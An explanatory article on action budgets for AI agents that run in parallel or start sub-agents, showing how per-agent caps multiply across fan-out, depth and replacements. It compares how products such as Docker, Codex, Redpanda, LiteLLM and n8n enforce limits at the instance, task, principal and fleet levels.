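# Action budgets for AI agents that run in parallel or start sub-agents

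## What an action budget is and how one task becomes many agents

An action budget is a limit on the total number or cost of the actions that an AI agent may take within a stated scope and period. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools. It reads a request, chooses a step such as sending an email or changing a database record, reads the result and chooses the next step, often without a person approving each one. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives three examples: a purchasing agent that may spend at most $500, an agent handling an outage that may make at most 20 changes to live systems, and a research agent that may make at most 100 paid calls to outside services.

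An action budget shrinks with use, whereas a permission does not. Permission to send email determines whether an agent may send any at all, and it stays the same however many the agent sends. Two agents can therefore hold the same permission without getting in each other's way, but if they share a budget with one email left, only one of them can send it.

One budget can cover several resources. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets a ceiling *b*ᵢ for each resource *i* and requires that *c*ᵢ(*t*), the amount consumed up to any time *t*, satisfy *c*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for all *i*. Its sample values include 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), 50 calls to outside services and $5.00 of external cost. The work ends when any one resource runs out, even if others remain. Ceilings on tokens and money mostly limit what an agent costs to run. Ready-made tools offer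 less support for ceilings on emails or payments, which limit what an agent does to other people. The budget feature in Docker's agent software, for instance, has three limits, on dollars, tokens and working time.

Whoever sets a budget also needs to state the period it covers. The kind of budget that Docker's *Budget* describes lasts for one session. Spending adds up across every message the user sends, and a new session starts with a full allowance. Someone who opens ten sessions therefore has ten budgets, which the person who set the limit may not have intended.

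### Instances, orchestrators and task trees

Counting is easy while one agent does all the work. It gets harder because agents now routinely start other agents.

An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own sequence of actions and its own context, which is the text available to the model (instructions, the conversation so far and results from its tools). Two instances of the same model share neither. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, a sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it receives a message summarising its part of the task, but not the earlier conversation or the files already read, and it returns a summary when it finishes. Calling the same sub-agent again creates a second instance unless the first is resumed. This complicates budgeting, because a sub-agent's context doesn't show how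 many emails the other sub-agents have sent unless an outside system adds that number.

An orchestrator is an agent that breaks a task into parts and starts other agents, called sub-agents, to do them. Starting several at the same time is called fan-out. *SwarmBench* (2026), a study of how well language models orchestrate, describes an orchestrator that creates sub-agents while the task is running and gives each its own role, model and tools. Because the set of sub-agents isn't fixed beforehand, whoever sets the budget usually doesn't know how many agents will draw on it.

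Sometimes a program does part of the orchestration. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a feature in which the model writes a script, including its loops and branches, and the script starts the agents. Anthropic says a run usually uses dozens to hundreds of agents.

Sub-agents can often start other sub-agents. The task tree is the first agent plus every agent started beneath it, at any depth. Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation by default. The agent software OpenClaw allows five, with up to five active children for each agent, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. Those two settings alone would allow a tree of 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 agents, but a separate default lets only eight sub-agents run at a time.

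### How many agents one task involves

The largest well-documented case is from September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running concurrently found the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the same number of agents, taken from the company's announcement. A related problem, on the Euler equations, took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours.

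That was a research effort on an unreleased model, and few people setting an email limit will face anything like it, but some consumer products also split one task among many agents. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* describes a feature for paying subscribers of its Kimi assistant that, since an upgrade in April 2026, has run up to 300 sub-agents at once and made over 4,000 tool calls in a task. (A tool call is one use of one tool, roughly the unit that an action budget counts.) In one of the company's examples, Kimi used 300 sub-agents to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. If 4,000 calls were spread evenly among 300 agents, each would make about 13, too few for any single agent's record to look unusual.

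Ordinary office work produces much smaller trees. In the accounting tasks of *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started sub-agents in 89% of its runs and averaged 4.9 per task. Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5 averaged between 2.3 and 3.2, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 rarely delegated (0.2 to 0.4 per task). The study attributes heavy delegation to model preference, since it found no performance gains that would explain it. If that is right, a company that switches models could go from almost no sub-agents to about five per task without changing its instructions or limits.

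Suppose a company has made a billing error and lets an agent send at most 500 emails to the affected customers. The agent acts as orchestrator and divides the customer list among 12 workers, each of which may start 4 helpers. If they all do, there are 1 + 12 + (12 × 4) = 61 instances, each with the tool for sending email.

### Budgets, rate limits and concurrency limits

People use the word "limit" for three different things here, and only the budget caps the total.

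| Limit | What it bounds | In the billing example | When capacity returns |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Action budget | The total number or cost of actions | 500 emails for the job | Only when someone raises the figure |
| Rate limit | Actions per unit of time | 100 emails an hour | When the next hour starts |
| Concurrency limit | Instances running at once | 20 agents at a time | When a running agent finishes |

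For the first five hours, a rate limit of 100 emails an hour is stricter than a total budget of 500, but over a full day it would allow the agents to send 2,400 emails. Rate limits protect a mail server from sudden load and give people time to notice a mistake, so a company may well want one alongside its budget.

A concurrency limit does even less to restrict the total number of actions. If only 20 of the 61 agents can run at once, the other 41 may run later, and each can still send as many emails as it likes. Claude Code limits ordinary sub-agents this way. When 20 are running, an attempt to start another fails, but Anthropic sets no limit on how many may run over a whole session. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, allows six open agent threads and one level of sub-agents, so the helpers in the billing example could not start. OpenAI warns that if users allow deeper nesting, the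 cap on open threads does not remove the risk to cost and predictability.

Some products also cap the total number of agents. Anthropic's scripted workflows run at most 16 agents at a time by default and at most 1,000 over the whole run, with the second limit meant to stop runaway loops. OpenClaw's *Swarm*, an experimental feature for scripted fan-out, defaults to 8 children running, 50 live at once and 200 over the lifetime of a group. These totals limit the number of agents but not the number of actions, so a group that stays within 200 agents can send 200 emails or 20,000.

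Ye and Tan compared eight widely used frameworks for building agents and found that all of them had iteration caps, timeouts, and at least partial support for rate limits and token limits. None had a cost budget or a rule that keeps the allowances of sub-agents within that of the parent. Docker's software, which was not among the eight, has a cost budget for the whole run that every sub-agent draws on. Docker explains in its documentation that separate allowances would multiply with the number of sub-agents.

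### Hard limits and alerts

Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in an engineering team's research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days, and the team found out from a $47,000 bill. The system had no spending limit and no live cost monitoring, either of which might have helped. A hard limit blocks any action that would exceed it, while an alert only reports that use has passed some level, so it helps only if someone reads it in time and can stop the run.

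Claude Code's workflows have both a warning and a hard limit. A "Large workflow" warning appears on the user's screen when a run schedules more than 25 agents or its projected use passes 1.5 million tokens. Anthropic describes the warning as advisory, meaning it doesn't pause or limit the run. The hard limit is 1,000 agents, so between 25 and 1,000, only a user who is watching can hold the run back.

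Telling an agent its budget does not enforce it. An instruction such as "send no more than 500 emails" is still worth including, because the agent may well comply. Anthropic offers a size guideline, such as "fewer than 10 agents", but the model receives this as advice, and a prompt that calls for a different scale overrides it. Ye and Tan cite research on a method called TALE in which language models often exceeded the token budgets in their instructions when those budgets were tight. *Bounded Agents* (2026) argues that a budget should be set when the session starts and tracked by the surrounding infrastructure, and that the agent should not be able to negotiate it. The paper applies this to six limits, including the depth of delegation and the number of irreversible effects.

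Even a limit that stops the work can take effect slightly late. Docker's software checks its budgets between turns (a turn is one round of the model's work), so the turn under way can push spending past the ceiling. The sample message in the documentation shows $0.0312 used out of $0.0300, an overshoot of 4%. An overshoot of a fraction of a cent hardly matters, but if the company checked its email count the same way, an agent could start a turn at 499 emails, email 40 customers during that turn, and stop at 539. To enforce an email budget exactly, the software has to check it before sending each email.

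A system can also refuse new agents in more than one way. OpenClaw queues child agents that exceed its concurrency limit and starts them when there is room, but it rejects any that exceed the group's lifetime total. This is sensible because running slots become free again, but the lifetime total never resets, so an agent queued for that reason would wait forever.

Claude Code's limit of 20 running sub-agents has exceptions. Resuming a finished sub-agent takes up a running slot without checking the limit, so resumed agents can push the count above 20. The ultracode setting, which has the model plan a workflow for every substantial task, turns the limit off for the session and also hides the large-run warning.

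### Whose 500 emails?

The company in the example is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. *Bounded Agents* uses the word more broadly, for every party in the chain of delegated authority, starting with the human. The narrower sense suits budgets better because the right to send 500 emails comes from the company, and the 61 instances only exercise parts of it.

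Those instances may all send through one service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. Programs often share such logins. OpenClaw, for instance, lets all sub-agents fall back on shared login profiles and does not yet support complete separation of logins between agents. If the 61 instances share a login, the mail server's records show a single sender. Programs unrelated to the billing error might also use that login to send invoices and password resets.

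The fleet is every agent instance that one operator runs, across all tasks and users. If a colleague in customer support starts a second run about the same error the next morning, its agents belong to a different task tree but the same fleet, and they write to the same customers.

The instruction "at most 500 emails" is incomplete because it doesn't specify whom the limit covers or where the emails are counted. The limit could apply to each instance, the task, the company as principal or the whole fleet, and these readings allow very different totals. Where the emails are counted matters just as much. A tally in one worker's context leaves out what the other eleven have sent. The orchestrator can add up its workers' reports, but it receives them after the emails have been sent. A counter on the service account includes every email as it is sent, even password resets, so identifying the billing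 job's emails requires a label on each one.

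## Why a cap on each agent does not limit the total

Suppose the company expects about ten agents to do the work, so it divides its limit of 500 emails by 10 and allows each agent 50. The software counts each agent's emails separately and blocks the 51st. Even if every count is correct, the job can send far more than 500 emails, because the company hasn't limited the number of agents.

### Multiplying the cap by the number of agents

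If each instance may take at most *c* actions and *N* instances run, the total can reach *N* × *c* without any instance exceeding its cap. The orchestrator and its 12 workers could send 13 × 50 = 650 emails, already more than the intended 500. If every worker also starts its 4 helpers, there are 61 instances, which could send 61 × 50 = 3,050 emails, about six times the intended number.

A run that goes well stays far below that figure. If the list has 450 customers and the agents divide it cleanly, they send 450 emails and nobody finds out that the limit was loose. But if each worker emails its whole share and then passes the same share to its helpers, which email those customers again, the agents send 900 emails. Each worker has sent about 38 and each helper about 9, so no cap has blocked anything.

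The number of agents can grow quickly with depth. Call the first agent depth 0, and let every agent above the bottom layer start *b* others, down to depth *d*. The number of instances is then

*N* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ,

which for *b* greater than 1 equals (*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (*b* − 1). With a cap of 50 emails per agent, this gives:

| Sub-agents started by each agent | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
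| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 2 | 3 agents, 150 emails | 7 agents, 350 emails | 15 agents, 750 emails |
| 5 | 6 agents, 300 emails | 31 agents, 1,550 emails | 156 agents, 7,800 emails |
| 10 | 11 agents, 550 emails | 111 agents, 5,550 emails | 1,111 agents, 55,550 emails |

When each agent starts two or more others, the bottom layer contains most of the instances. In the billing job, it contains 48 of the 61 instances, and those 48 could send 2,400 of the 3,050 possible emails. The orchestrator didn't start any of them, and the company may not have known they would exist.

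A smaller cap would help only if the company knew *N* in advance. For 61 agents, a cap of 8 keeps the total to 488. If the workers don't need helpers, the 13 remaining agents can send only 104 emails, and most customers get none. If the tree grows to 63 agents, the total can reach 504, which is over the limit again. Even switching models can change *N*. At the averages in *APEX-Accounting*, a cap of 50 would have allowed a total of 60 to 295 emails, depending on the model.

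Software makers have chosen different defaults. Docker has agents share a budget to avoid this multiplication, but it also lets users define several named budgets, each shared by all the agents that list its name. If each agent has its own named budget, the limits add up again, so ten agents with $0.50 each could spend $5 unless the user also sets a budget for the whole run. The default budget in Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* instead gives every agent an independent pool for each period. This keeps one busy agent from using up another's allowance, but the combined limit rises with every agent added.

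In *Multi-agent crews and runaway spend*, a discussion on the forum of the agent framework CrewAI, one contributor points out that five agents with separate limits can together spend five times the intended cap. Another contributor tested two processes that each kept their own count against a budget of 500 units, and together they spent 1,000. When both processes reserved their spending in one shared record, they stopped at exactly 500. The second contributor discloses that they build a tool in this area, but the test is easy to repeat.

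### Replacements start with a full allowance

An agent may finish, crash, run out of time or reach a limit. If the software then starts a new instance with a fresh cap, *N* has to include both instances. The exposure therefore depends on how many instances have ever started, not how many are running now.

Suppose each of the 12 workers crashes after 30 emails and its replacement receives a new allowance of 50. Each worker and its replacement can send 80 emails between them, for a total of 960, even though no more than 12 workers run at once.

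A concurrency limit doesn't prevent this, because it limits how fast the agents send emails but not how many they send in total. If 20 agents can run at a time and each is capped at 50 emails, the first 20 can send 1,000. As those stop, 20 more can replace them and send another 1,000. If each agent takes ten minutes to use up its allowance, the group can send 6,000 emails an hour for as long as replacements keep starting. *Build and manage agents*, the documentation for the office automation tool n8n, describes a limit of this kind, where users choose how many sub-agents may run in parallel.

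The cap can itself cause replacements. Suppose a worker with 60 customers to email reaches its cap of 50 emails and reports that ten customers are left. An orchestrator trying to finish the job could sensibly start another worker for those ten, and the new worker would be allowed to send 50 more emails. A contributor to *Multi-agent crews and runaway spend* warns of a similar problem with refused payments. If the tool only returns an error, the delegating agent may try the same action again, so the budget control creates another retry loop. The contributor suggests returning the remaining budget and stating explicitly that a retry is not allowed, so that the agent can narrow the task or return a partial result.

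Resetting an agent's budget would have the same effect as replacing the agent, and Redpanda blocks one way to reset it. An administrator can give an agent its own limit in place of the default. If a default budget exists, deleting and recreating that limit partway through a period doesn't clear the agent's past spending, because the count is tied to the agent's name, not to that limit. A cap on short-lived sub-agents would need something similar, with each replacement inheriting its predecessor's count. Even then, someone could get a fresh budget by starting the whole job again as a new task.

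### Limiting depth or the number of agents started

A depth limit removes the lower layers of the tree. If the company allows only one layer of sub-agents, the 48 helpers can't start, and the most emails the agents can send falls from 3,050 to 650. The tree is also easier to watch because only one agent starts others.

Limiting depth alone doesn't limit the total. An orchestrator that directly starts 300 sub-agents is only one layer deep, but with a cap of 50 emails each, the 301 agents could send 15,050. The company also has to limit how many children each agent may start, counting those that have finished. OpenClaw's limit counts only active children, so more agents can start over the life of a task than the 3,906 in its largest possible tree.

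Flattening the tree means a worker can no longer divide a difficult share, so it has to do everything itself, which takes longer and fills more of its context. The orchestrator can instead start more workers directly, but it then has to read all their reports.

Limiting the number of instances ever started gives a firmer guarantee. If at most *L* instances may start during a task, the total can't exceed *L* × *c*, regardless of the tree's shape or how many agents crash. A limit of 10 starts with 50 emails each would hold the billing job to 500 emails, as would 50 starts with 10 emails each.

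The guaranteed maximum depends on those two numbers and can still be high. If each agent can send 50 emails, Anthropic's limit of 1,000 agents in a scripted workflow would permit 50,000 emails, and OpenClaw's lifetime limit of 200 agents would permit 10,000.

Setting *L* low enough to protect the budget can leave the job unfinished. With ten starts, the company couldn't run the 12 workers it wanted. An agent that only looks up addresses would use one of the ten starts without sending anything. An agent that crashes also wastes the rest of its allowance. If three of ten agents fail after 5 emails each and the other seven send 50 each, the total is 365. The company then has 135 emails left in its budget but no starts left to send them.

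A single count for the whole job avoids this waste, because the limit stays at 500 whether 10 agents start or 1,000. A cap on each agent is still worth keeping, since it stops one faulty agent from using all 500. The limits on depth and starts still help keep running costs down.

### Overruns on record

The multiplication is simple arithmetic, but how often it causes trouble in practice is harder to establish. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 110 entries about agents and their budgets from 21 open-source projects, covering 2023 to April 2026. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns, 28 are gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for budget features, and 5 are borderline.

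Khan started with GitHub repositories that had agent-related tags and at least 1,000 stars. The sample included only projects with an option for limiting budget, cost or tokens, or a reported issue whose title mentioned an overrun or runaway spending. Khan then searched the projects' issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates.

Because this method searches for overruns, Khan warns that the catalogue can show that the same kinds of failure recur in independent projects, but not what share of agent systems overrun. It also omits private incidents and closed commercial products. As a partial check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without the budget keywords and found relevant entries in 12. One person coded this second sample, and many of its entries rest on a title and first comment.

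Eleven of the 110 entries, from six frameworks, concern delegation fan-out. That makes it the sixth most common of eight causes, well behind retry loops, with 27. The exact count deserves little weight, because a second person who sorted the entries by cause without seeing Khan's choices agreed with them only moderately. Cohen's kappa was 0.44, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The two raters agreed much more on the type of each entry, such as a bug or a feature request, with a kappa of 0.837. The eleven entries come from the full set of 110, so they are not necessarily all among the 63 confirmed overruns.

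Khan describes the fan-out cases mainly as sibling agents that check one shared budget at the same moment and all find room in it, which is a different fault from separate per-agent allowances adding up. The entries support the broader point that limits which work for one agent often fail once it delegates, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the cause is *N* × *c*.

Khan also ran a small test of the alternative, in which four sub-agents worked at once under a shared cap of $0.05. They spent $0.04 in total, while four separate $0.05 caps would have allowed $0.20. The test shows that a shared cap can hold in a working system, but it involved only one framework, one model provider and one workload, so it does not show how well a shared cap works elsewhere.

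#### Ten agents and one session limit

A developer's account from September 2026 illustrates how a total can escape notice. *Day 2｜十個 Agent，仍只有一個主控* (roughly, "Ten agents, still only one controller"; sepher, 2026) describes dividing a visual check of a batch of pages among ten agents. The job looked ideal for parallel work because the rules were fixed and left no room for judgement. Each agent checked its own range of pages and used between 400,000 and 570,000 tokens. Together they used between 4 and 5.7 million, and the session hit a limit and stopped.

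By sepher's account, no single agent had behaved unreasonably. Each was working through its own pages, and sepher could see that ten agents were running, but no display showed their total use. Since sepher doesn't report having set any per-agent caps, the case doesn't show that such caps failed. But a cap of 600,000 tokens per agent, which might have seemed prudent, would have blocked none of the ten. A limit on the session did stop the work, but the surviving record is one line in a file of project rules, which sepher says is too brief to establish which kind of limit it was.

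Afterwards sepher wrote a rule that each agent should receive a smaller piece of work. This would lower each agent's usage but wouldn't by itself reduce the total, because twenty agents using 250,000 tokens each consume as much as ten using 500,000. Under two further rules, the main agent must not run repetitive commands itself and sub-agents must send short reports. sepher hasn't repeated the job under the new rules and doesn't claim any measured improvement.

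Those further rules were prompted by another session, whose costs sepher broke down on 1 September. The main agent accounted for 58.8% of the cost, or $119.10. It had run 140 commands and received 27 reports averaging 8,691 characters, although the instructions asked for no more than 15 lines. The original conversation is lost, so sepher can't recheck the counts of commands and reports. If those counts are right, a token cap on the sub-agents alone could leave out the most expensive agent in the tree, which has more to read with every sub-agent it starts.

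### n8n extends its budgets to sub-agents

n8n added spending controls for agents in version 2.43, on 6 October 2026. According to n8n's *Release notes* (2026), users can set a monthly budget for an agent and a spending cap for each session, with an optional alert at between 10% and 100% of the monthly figure. Two weeks later, on 20 October, version 2.45 included a change that Releasebot's *n8n Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's detailed release notes, lists as "Apply budget alerts and stops to sub-agent run". The wording suggests that, until then, an agent could delegate work to a sub-agent whose run the budget would not stop.

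n8n's page of feature updates omits the change from its entry for 2.45 and directs readers to GitHub for full details. The one-line description leaves unclear whose budget applies. In n8n, a sub-agent is another published agent that a user has attached to the first. If its spending now counts against the first agent's budget, attaching more sub-agents no longer raises the total limit. If n8n instead checks each sub-agent against its own budget, attaching more still raises it. A company that relies on the feature could test this by giving two agents different caps and having one delegate to the other.

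n8n's older usage quota offers no protection against fan-out. Plans come with a number of executions, and n8n's *Changelog* explains that one turn with an agent counts as one execution, while calls to sub-agents don't count separately. A message that leads an agent to call thirty sub-agents therefore uses the same quota as one that it answers alone. This makes the bill easier to predict, but someone watching the quota for signs of unusual activity would see no difference.

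Since version 2.48, released on 10 November, n8n has stopped agent runs when the customer's prepaid credits run out, according to Releasebot. The whole n8n installation shares those credits, so adding agents doesn't add credits. However, they cover only services paid for through n8n, and an agent can also use the customer's own accounts with model providers. The owner can also switch on automatic top-ups, with an optional monthly limit.

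## Choosing whether the limit applies to an instance, a task, a principal or a fleet

An email limit has to apply to an agent instance, the billing job, the company or the whole fleet. The choice determines which emails count toward the limit and which agents have to stop when it is reached. Applying the limit more widely covers more of the ways the total can grow, but it also stops more agents that have done nothing wrong.

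### One agent instance

A limit on each instance bounds the damage from one faulty agent. If a worker gets stuck and keeps emailing the same customer, a cap of 50 stops it after the 50th email, while the other 60 instances carry on. The cap doesn't limit the total number of emails all the instances send, and an instance that replaces the stuck worker may start its count again from zero.

PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents, lets a developer set a maximum spend in dollars for each run of an agent. The software compares the agent's running total with that maximum after every call to the model, so the last call can take the agent over it. By default, the software then stops the agent and raises an error containing the agent's name and spending. The developer can instead choose a warning, which lets the agent continue.

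Redpanda's per-agent budgets keep one count for each agent name, across instances and tasks, until the day, week or month ends. If all 12 workers run under one name, they share an allowance with each other and with any later job that uses that name in the same period. If each has its own name, the job has 12 allowances. Calls that a user makes directly, without an agent, don't count towards these budgets.

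### One task

A limit on the task covers the first agent and every agent started beneath it, so a budget of 500 emails for the job allows 500 in total. When the budget runs out, the whole tree has to stop sending, including workers that have barely started, and customers at the end of the list may not get an email. The limit covers only one job, so if the colleague in customer support starts a second run the next morning, that run has its own 500 emails.

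Docker applies its run-wide budget at roughly this level. A run that reaches any of its limits stops without a prompt to continue, and someone has to raise the limit in the configuration file. The time limit counts the combined working time of every agent's turns, so ten agents working in parallel for one minute use ten minutes. The dollar limit doesn't count usage of models without a known price, so a company that runs its own model could run agents all day under a $5 limit unless it enters a price or also sets a token limit.

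A session only approximates a task, since someone who handles three jobs in one Docker session has one budget for all three.

OpenAI added a comparable setting to its coding agent, Codex, in June 2026. The developer rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)* describes a token budget shared by all agent threads in one rollout, meaning a session and the agents it starts. OpenAI's *示例配置* ("Sample configuration") still labels the feature "under development and off by default", so a Codex user can't assume that the limit is active. According to Vaughan, in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, once the shared budget runs out, each thread stops when it next records its use. Ten threads that each finish a 2,000-token response after the budget runs out would overshoot it by 20,000 tokens. Vaughan adds that, as of September 2026, users could not look up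 the remaining balance, which appeared only in reminders to the model.

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from agents to model providers. According to LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, an administrator can cap a session at, say, 25 model calls or $5. The gateway recognises a session by an identifier that the caller sends with each request. An administrator can make the gateway reject requests with no identifier, but a sub-agent that sends a new identifier still gets a fresh count. The counters expire after an hour by default, so the count for a longer job could restart from zero. Because administrators set the limits in each agent's settings, a company that uses several registered agents on one job should test whether a shared identifier gives them one count or several.

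A shared run identifier isn't enough to enforce a shared limit. While building TokenOps, a tool for controlling what a run of agents costs, Microsoft found that two agents with the same run identifier could spend up to $4 under a $2 limit, because each ran in its own process with its own count. The system had passed every test before the developers noticed the bug and moved the count into one shared ledger.

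A monthly cap of $5,000 on a team or account lets one bad run use the whole $5,000. Microsoft also argues that such a cap can't stop a runaway task, because it takes effect only after the run has finished. But tools such as Redpanda's check the running total before each request, so they can stop a run partway through. In 27 scored trials of TokenOps, which limits spending on each run, the average cost of a run fell from $0.068 to $0.014. The tool also switched agents to cheaper models and shortened their prompts, so the trials don't show how much of the saving came from the limit.

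### One principal

A limit on the principal applies to the combined total from separate tasks, once the company has decided which tasks count together. Suppose the company allows its agents to send 800 customer emails a week across all jobs. If the billing job sends 500 and the colleague repeats it in the same week, the second run can send at most 300. The total excludes emails sent on someone else's authority and any that the software records under the wrong principal.

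The drawback is that unrelated work stops too. Once the two billing runs have used the 800 emails, an agent that sends delivery notices has to wait until the following week.

Snowflake's *Cortex Agents shared resource budgets* describes a limit shared by a group of people who use the same agent. A company might tag the members of its finance department and give them 500 credits a month to share. When the group has used a chosen percentage of the budget, Snowflake runs a procedure that the company has written, such as one that removes the group's access. That procedure would cut off everyone in finance, even someone who hasn't used the agent that month. The company can readmit particular users and set a second stop at 200%, which in effect raises the budget to 1,000 credits.

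Snowflake warns that enforcement can come up to eight hours after a group exceeds its budget, or up to two hours with a faster setting. That delay may be tolerable for a monthly bill, but if the billing agents were sending 100 emails an hour, they could send 800 more in eight hours.

### The whole fleet

If a company runs all its own agents, a limit on the principal and a limit on the fleet cover the same actions. They differ when one operator works for several principals. Suppose a contractor runs email agents for 40 companies, each with a limit of 800 emails a week. If a faulty software update affects them all, the agents can send 32,000 emails in a week without any company exceeding its limit. A fleet limit of 10,000 a week would cap the contractor's total and might keep its mail provider from blocking it.

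When the fleet reaches its limit, the agents of all 40 companies stop, including any that the fault didn't affect. So the contractor has good reason to set this limit well above normal use and rely on narrower limits for everyday control.

Lens's *Spending Controls* describes monthly limits for an agent, a team and an organisation, using $100, $1,000 and $5,000 as examples. When an agent reaches its limit, only that agent stops. When a team or organisation reaches its limit, all of its agents stop. Lens counts only model costs, and only for managed agents that send their requests through its proxy. It doesn't count desktop AI tools, which the provider bills directly. When their software can't read the budget, both Lens and Redpanda let requests through without a limit.

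A wide limit can count use that a narrower one misses. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that customers can divide their organisation into workspaces and limit spending in each. A limit on the default workspace may not count some use, including sessions of the agents that Anthropic hosts, but the organisation's limit applies to that use too.

The products also differ in how long a count lasts and what happens at the end of it:

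| Product | Who shares one count | When the count restarts | What happens at the limit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| PraisonAI | One run of one agent | With the next run | The agent stops with an error, by default |
| Redpanda | All instances under one agent name | Each day, week or month | The gateway rejects that agent's requests |
| Docker, run-wide budget | Every agent in a session | With a new session | The whole run stops |
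| Codex, as Vaughan describes it | Every agent thread in a session | With a new session | Each thread stops at its next accounting point |
| LiteLLM | Requests with the same session identifier | After an hour, by default | The gateway rejects further requests |
| Snowflake | Users with the same tag | Each month | The company's own procedure runs |
| Lens | An agent, a team or an organisation | Each day, week or month | The proxy rejects requests at the level concerned |

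All these budgets measure model use, for example in money, tokens, calls or working time. A company that wants to limit emails has to count them itself, but it can apply the limit at any of the same levels.

### One shared pot or a budget for each agent

Docker favours one shared budget, so that the total allowance doesn't multiply as more agents run, but PraisonAI recommends a budget for each agent "rather than one shared limit", because research agents typically cost more than formatting agents.

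Separate budgets make the most sense when a developer has fixed the team in advance. In PraisonAI's example, a researcher may spend $1.00 and a writer $0.50, so the developer knows before the work starts that the total is about $1.50. If the two shared $1.50, the researcher could spend all of it and leave nothing for the writer to write up the research. Separate budgets also make faults easier to find, because a writer that spends $0.60 has exceeded its own limit, while the extra $0.10 might go unnoticed in a shared budget.

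A per-run limit caps total spending only if the number of runs stays fixed. PraisonAI's limit applies to one run of an agent, so a program that runs a researcher agent with a $1.00 limit five times can spend up to $5.00. Docker's design, in which agents share one budget, suits work where agents start other agents or where nobody knows beforehand which part will be expensive. A worker with an easy part leaves more of the budget for a worker with a hard one.

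The billing job should use a shared budget. Its workers and helpers all do the same work, so their roles don't justify different allowances, and the company cares how many emails go out, whichever agent sends them. PraisonAI's advice is better suited to a report produced by one researcher and one writer, especially if the writer has to run last.

A developer can approximate separate budgets in Docker by giving each agent its own budget name and adding a ceiling for the whole run. This limits what the researcher can spend, but Docker stops the whole run when any named budget runs out, so a researcher that overspends also ends the writer's work. With PraisonAI, the developer can write a program that catches the researcher's error and gives the writer whatever the researcher has found.

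### How operating systems limit a process and its children

Operating systems had this problem long before AI agents, because a running program, called a process, can start others. Linux can limit the total processor time that a process uses. A child process inherits its parent's limits (Linux manual pages, *getrlimit(2)*), but its count of processor time starts at zero (Linux manual pages, *fork(2)*). A process with a 60-second limit and its ten children can therefore use 11 × 60 = 660 seconds in total. Under a per-agent cap, each sub-agent likewise gets its own full allowance.

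The same family of settings includes a per-user limit. It counts all the processes running under one user's identity, so each new process uses part of a shared allowance. Processes with certain administrative privileges are exempt.

Linux attaches limits to control groups, which are arranged in a tree. Heo (2015) explains in *Control Group v2* that a new process starts in its parent's group, and that a limit on a group also covers every group beneath it. An administrator can hand part of the tree to another user, who can create more groups and divide the resources among them but can't exceed the limits set above. That user also can't move processes into or out of that part of the tree. Agent systems need the same rule, because a sub-agent that could relabel itself as part of another task could use up that task's budget.

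Control groups can also stop every process in a tree with one command, and Heo says the command correctly handles processes that are starting at that moment. An operator stopping a task tree has a similar problem because a worker may be starting a helper just as the stop order goes out.

Control groups are a less helpful precedent for how to count, because they mostly limit resources that become available again, such as memory in use, processes in existence or processor time per period. An exiting process makes room for another, but sending an email can't be undone. An email budget therefore needs a lifetime total, like the limit on a process's total processor time, but kept for a whole tree of agents instead of a single process.

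### When several limits apply at once

An operator can set limits at all four levels together. Each email then adds one to every count it belongs to, and the software sends it only if every level has room. If *B*ᵥ is the limit at level *v* and *u*ᵥ is the amount already used there, an agent can send at most

min (*B*ᵥ − *u*ᵥ), taken over every level *v* from the agent to the top.

Suppose the contractor is running the billing job for the company, and the counts for one worker stand as follows:

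| Level | Limit | Sent | Left |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Worker | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Billing job | 500 | 488 | 12 |
| Company, this week | 800 | 740 | 60 |
| Contractor's fleet, this week | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

The worker can send 12 more emails if no other agent on the job sends any first. After that, none of the job's 61 instances can send more, even though this worker is still 8 emails below its own cap.

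Leaving one level unlimited doesn't remove the limits above it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* shows this with a parent group that may contain at most two processes and a child group with no limit of its own. A command that would need more than two processes fails in both groups.

Groups with separate budgets can also overlap without one containing the other. In one of Snowflake's examples, an agent has a budget of 1,000 credits for all its users, and the finance department has 500 credits for its own use. If the other departments use most of the 1,000, finance loses access before it has spent its 500, because every budget that covers an action must have room for it.

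#### Why the lower limits can add up to more

If each of the 61 instances has a cap of 50 emails, the caps add up to 3,050, but a job limit of 500 still holds. Every email adds one to the job's count, whichever agent sends it, and the software refuses the 501st. Raising the agents' caps therefore doesn't raise the job's limit. This assumes that the job's count stays correct when several agents send at once.

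The agents lose any assurance that they can use their full caps. Heo distinguishes limits, which may add up to more than the parent has, from allocations, which may not. If each of 12 workers has a limit of 50, ten of them can use up the job's 500 emails and leave the other two with none. If each instead has an allocation of 40, every worker can count on 40, but a worker with only 25 customers leaves 15 unused. Choosing the size of each share is a separate decision from choosing the level at which the limit applies.

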